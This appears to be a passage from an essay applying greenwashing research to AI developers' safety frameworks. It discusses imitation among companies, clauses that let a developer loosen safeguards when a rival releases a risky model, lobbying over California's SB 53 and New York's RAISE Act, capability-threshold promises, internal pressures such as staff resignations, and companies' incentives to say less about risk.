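Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks too. Meta and xAI released theirs, or drafts of them, in early 2025.

This looks like the imitation that Delmas and Burbano expected, but the common-shock problem applies here too. The first three developers could have influenced one another, or all three could have been responding to the public alarm about AI that followed ChatGPT. After Seoul, developers' promise to governments explains the timing just as well as imitation does. Now that California requires large developers to publish a framework, we can infer little about a developer's motives from the fact that it has one.

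Developers may have copied one another's frameworks only superficially. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they noted that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice but that not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently. A developer can easily adopt the same kind of document as its rivals without making its tests as demanding. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that companies matched their rivals' new initiatives more than they corrected their own faults.

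Rivalry has a clearer effect on how much developers promise. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and still keep its safeguards more protective. When Anthropic loosened its own pledge in 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

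Developers' explanations of their own conduct are not always reliable, but in this one a company admits that commercial or strategic pressure led it to promise less. A serious argument also supports the explanation. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones may end up with the most capable models. But every developer can make the same argument and call the others careless.

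Such clauses can also let one developer's release weaken safeguards at several others. Suppose Oak and Pine may each relax their safeguards if any competitor releases a dangerous model without such safeguards. If a third developer, Elm, does so, both may relax theirs without breaking a promise. A reader who remembers the safeguards but not the clause will have thought both companies safer than they were. The clause itself is honest, and a developer that states it prominently isn't safety-washing.

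### Permits and politics

In Kim and Lyon's study, growing utilities exaggerated their emission cuts, probably because they needed permits for new plants. AI developers are also growing fast and need approval for data centres. But the officials who grant it usually consider electricity, water, noise and land, so a reputation for safe models does little to help a developer get approval.

This could change. In September 2026, New York's governor announced transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements for data-centre developers and operators (Hallum, 2026, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*). The proposed successor to the RAISE Act could also limit the computing resources that AI companies use. If officials started using companies' safety records to decide which of them may build data centres or train models, Kim and Lyon's reasoning would apply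 directly.

The RAISE Act currently requires large developers to register before they operate a frontier model in New York. The registration form asks for the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. A developer can't improve its chances of registration by claiming to be safe, because the state is not choosing between good and bad applicants.

Avoiding new laws is a more plausible motive, as it seems to have been for American utilities in the 1990s. AI developers have promised outside audits while the White House considers making the accord binding. They have also lobbied. According to the Taiwanese news article *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta opposed the RAISE Act for a year, then announced their support about a month after the governor signed it.

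If that account is right, the companies' late support isn't necessarily hypocritical. The governor signed the law in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and they introduced the amendment in January (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment made the law much closer to California's, so the developers may have opposed the first version and accepted the second. OpenAI and Anthropic said that similar laws in two large states were good for policy, and a company that already has to obey California's law loses little by supporting a similar one in New York.

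Anthropic supported SB 53 in California while other parts of the industry opposed it. This counts against the idea that every developer makes voluntary promises to prevent binding rules. But Anthropic already published a framework, so the law would require fewer changes from it than from competitors that did not. Its support could reflect concern about safety, a commercial motive or both. The evidence lacks a case in which a developer used a voluntary promise to defeat a particular rule and then broke the promise.

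### Promises that begin at a threshold

Like net-zero pledges, AI safety frameworks earn companies credit before the expensive part begins. A net-zero pledge has a target date, whereas a safety framework usually promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. AI capabilities have advanced so quickly, however, that a model may reach a threshold within a year or two. OpenAI said in August that its Astra model had reached one.

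A developer benefits much less from putting off a cost for two years than for decades. If it discounts the future at 10 percent a year, safeguards that will cost $100 million in two years feel like a cost of about $83 million today, compared with about $10 million if they were paid for in 2050. Timing alone should therefore make developers take their promises much more seriously than companies with targets for 2050 do.

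But a developer has more control over when its deadline arrives than a firm with a 2050 target, because it usually chooses the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the threshold. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that it will either find a defensible reason to say the model has not reached the threshold or change the policy first. The expected cost of the promise then falls from $83 million to $33 million.

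The laws limit this freedom a little. California requires a large developer to publish a justification when it makes a material change to its framework, so quietly dropping a promise carries some legal risk. But no rule sets a standard for the justification. Developers also still set their own thresholds, and Google DeepMind has already made one of its thresholds harder to check.

OpenAI's account of pausing some work on Astra suggests that such promises can work. But outsiders hear when a developer announces that a result has reached a threshold, not when it decides that a borderline result falls just short.

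### Pressure inside the companies

In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling extremely capable AI, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received that share. This resembles the example from organisation theory in which a company sets up a sustainability department but gives it too few staff.

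Resignations are skewed evidence, because satisfied employees rarely explain in public why they are staying. Leike also joined Anthropic, a competitor, soon after resigning. Still, former staff have seen internal decisions that outsiders cannot.

Until 2024, OpenAI also discouraged such criticism by asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after journalists revealed them. Even without such terms, staff who hold shares in a young company have a reason to protect its image, because bad publicity could reduce their wealth. SB 53 now protects some employees who report serious dangers, though legislators removed contractors from that protection.

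The other internal drivers on Delmas and Burbano's list are harder to judge. One of them, poor internal information, is clearly present. According to the campaign groups' complaint, OpenAI did not discover the Hugging Face incident until days after it happened, and Anthropic's first search of its records missed relevant cases. But both companies later published what they learned, so poor information delayed the bad news without obviously leading to false claims.

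Research and publicity may be even less separate at an AI developer than at an oil company, because AI safety staff often help write the documents that describe a model's tests. Their involvement would prevent some innocent errors, such as a "recyclable" label left on a package that is no longer recyclable, but not optimism, since the people who designed the safeguards may be the most inclined to believe in them. It is not publicly known how much of executives' pay depends on release dates, sales or safety results, so we can only guess at the effect of bonuses.

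### Why a developer might say less

Kim and Lyon found that companies understate a good record when an important audience would dislike it. AI developers have other reasons to keep safety work quiet. A detailed account of how a model detects requests for weapons could help people get around the safeguards, and research methods may be trade secrets. But there is little evidence that any developer hides safety work because investors would consider it a waste of money.

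*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the objection that a ban on misleading statements gives companies an incentive not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. Lyon and Maxwell's model similarly predicts that companies will say less when penalties rise. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should reduce this effect. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they could still avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts, which are optional.

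Private lawsuits may discourage frankness more than the state laws do. The campaign groups' complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX quotes the companies' leaders at length. It includes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. The plaintiffs use these statements to argue that the companies know their products are dangerous. A lawyer who reads the complaint could sensibly advise executives to stop giving numerical estimates of the risk.

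Some developers may already be more careful about what they say. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google did not clearly state how likely their systems were to cause a catastrophe, according to 張. They also did not promise to withhold a model automatically if it failed an independent safety test. They may have been avoiding liability, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the likelihood of a catastrophe, so an honest witness might also have declined to give one.

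An AI developer can also benefit from talking about danger, because warning that a model is powerful enough to be dangerous advertises how capable it is. An oil company, by contrast, gains nothing by announcing that its fuel could ruin the climate. A developer can therefore exaggerate both the risks of AI in general and its own ability to control them. Delmas and Burbano left firms that publicise their failings out of their grid because they assumed firms wouldn't benefit from doing so, but that assumption doesn't hold for AI developers. How often a developer mentions catastrophe is weak evidence of its honesty without a separate check on whether its safeguards work.
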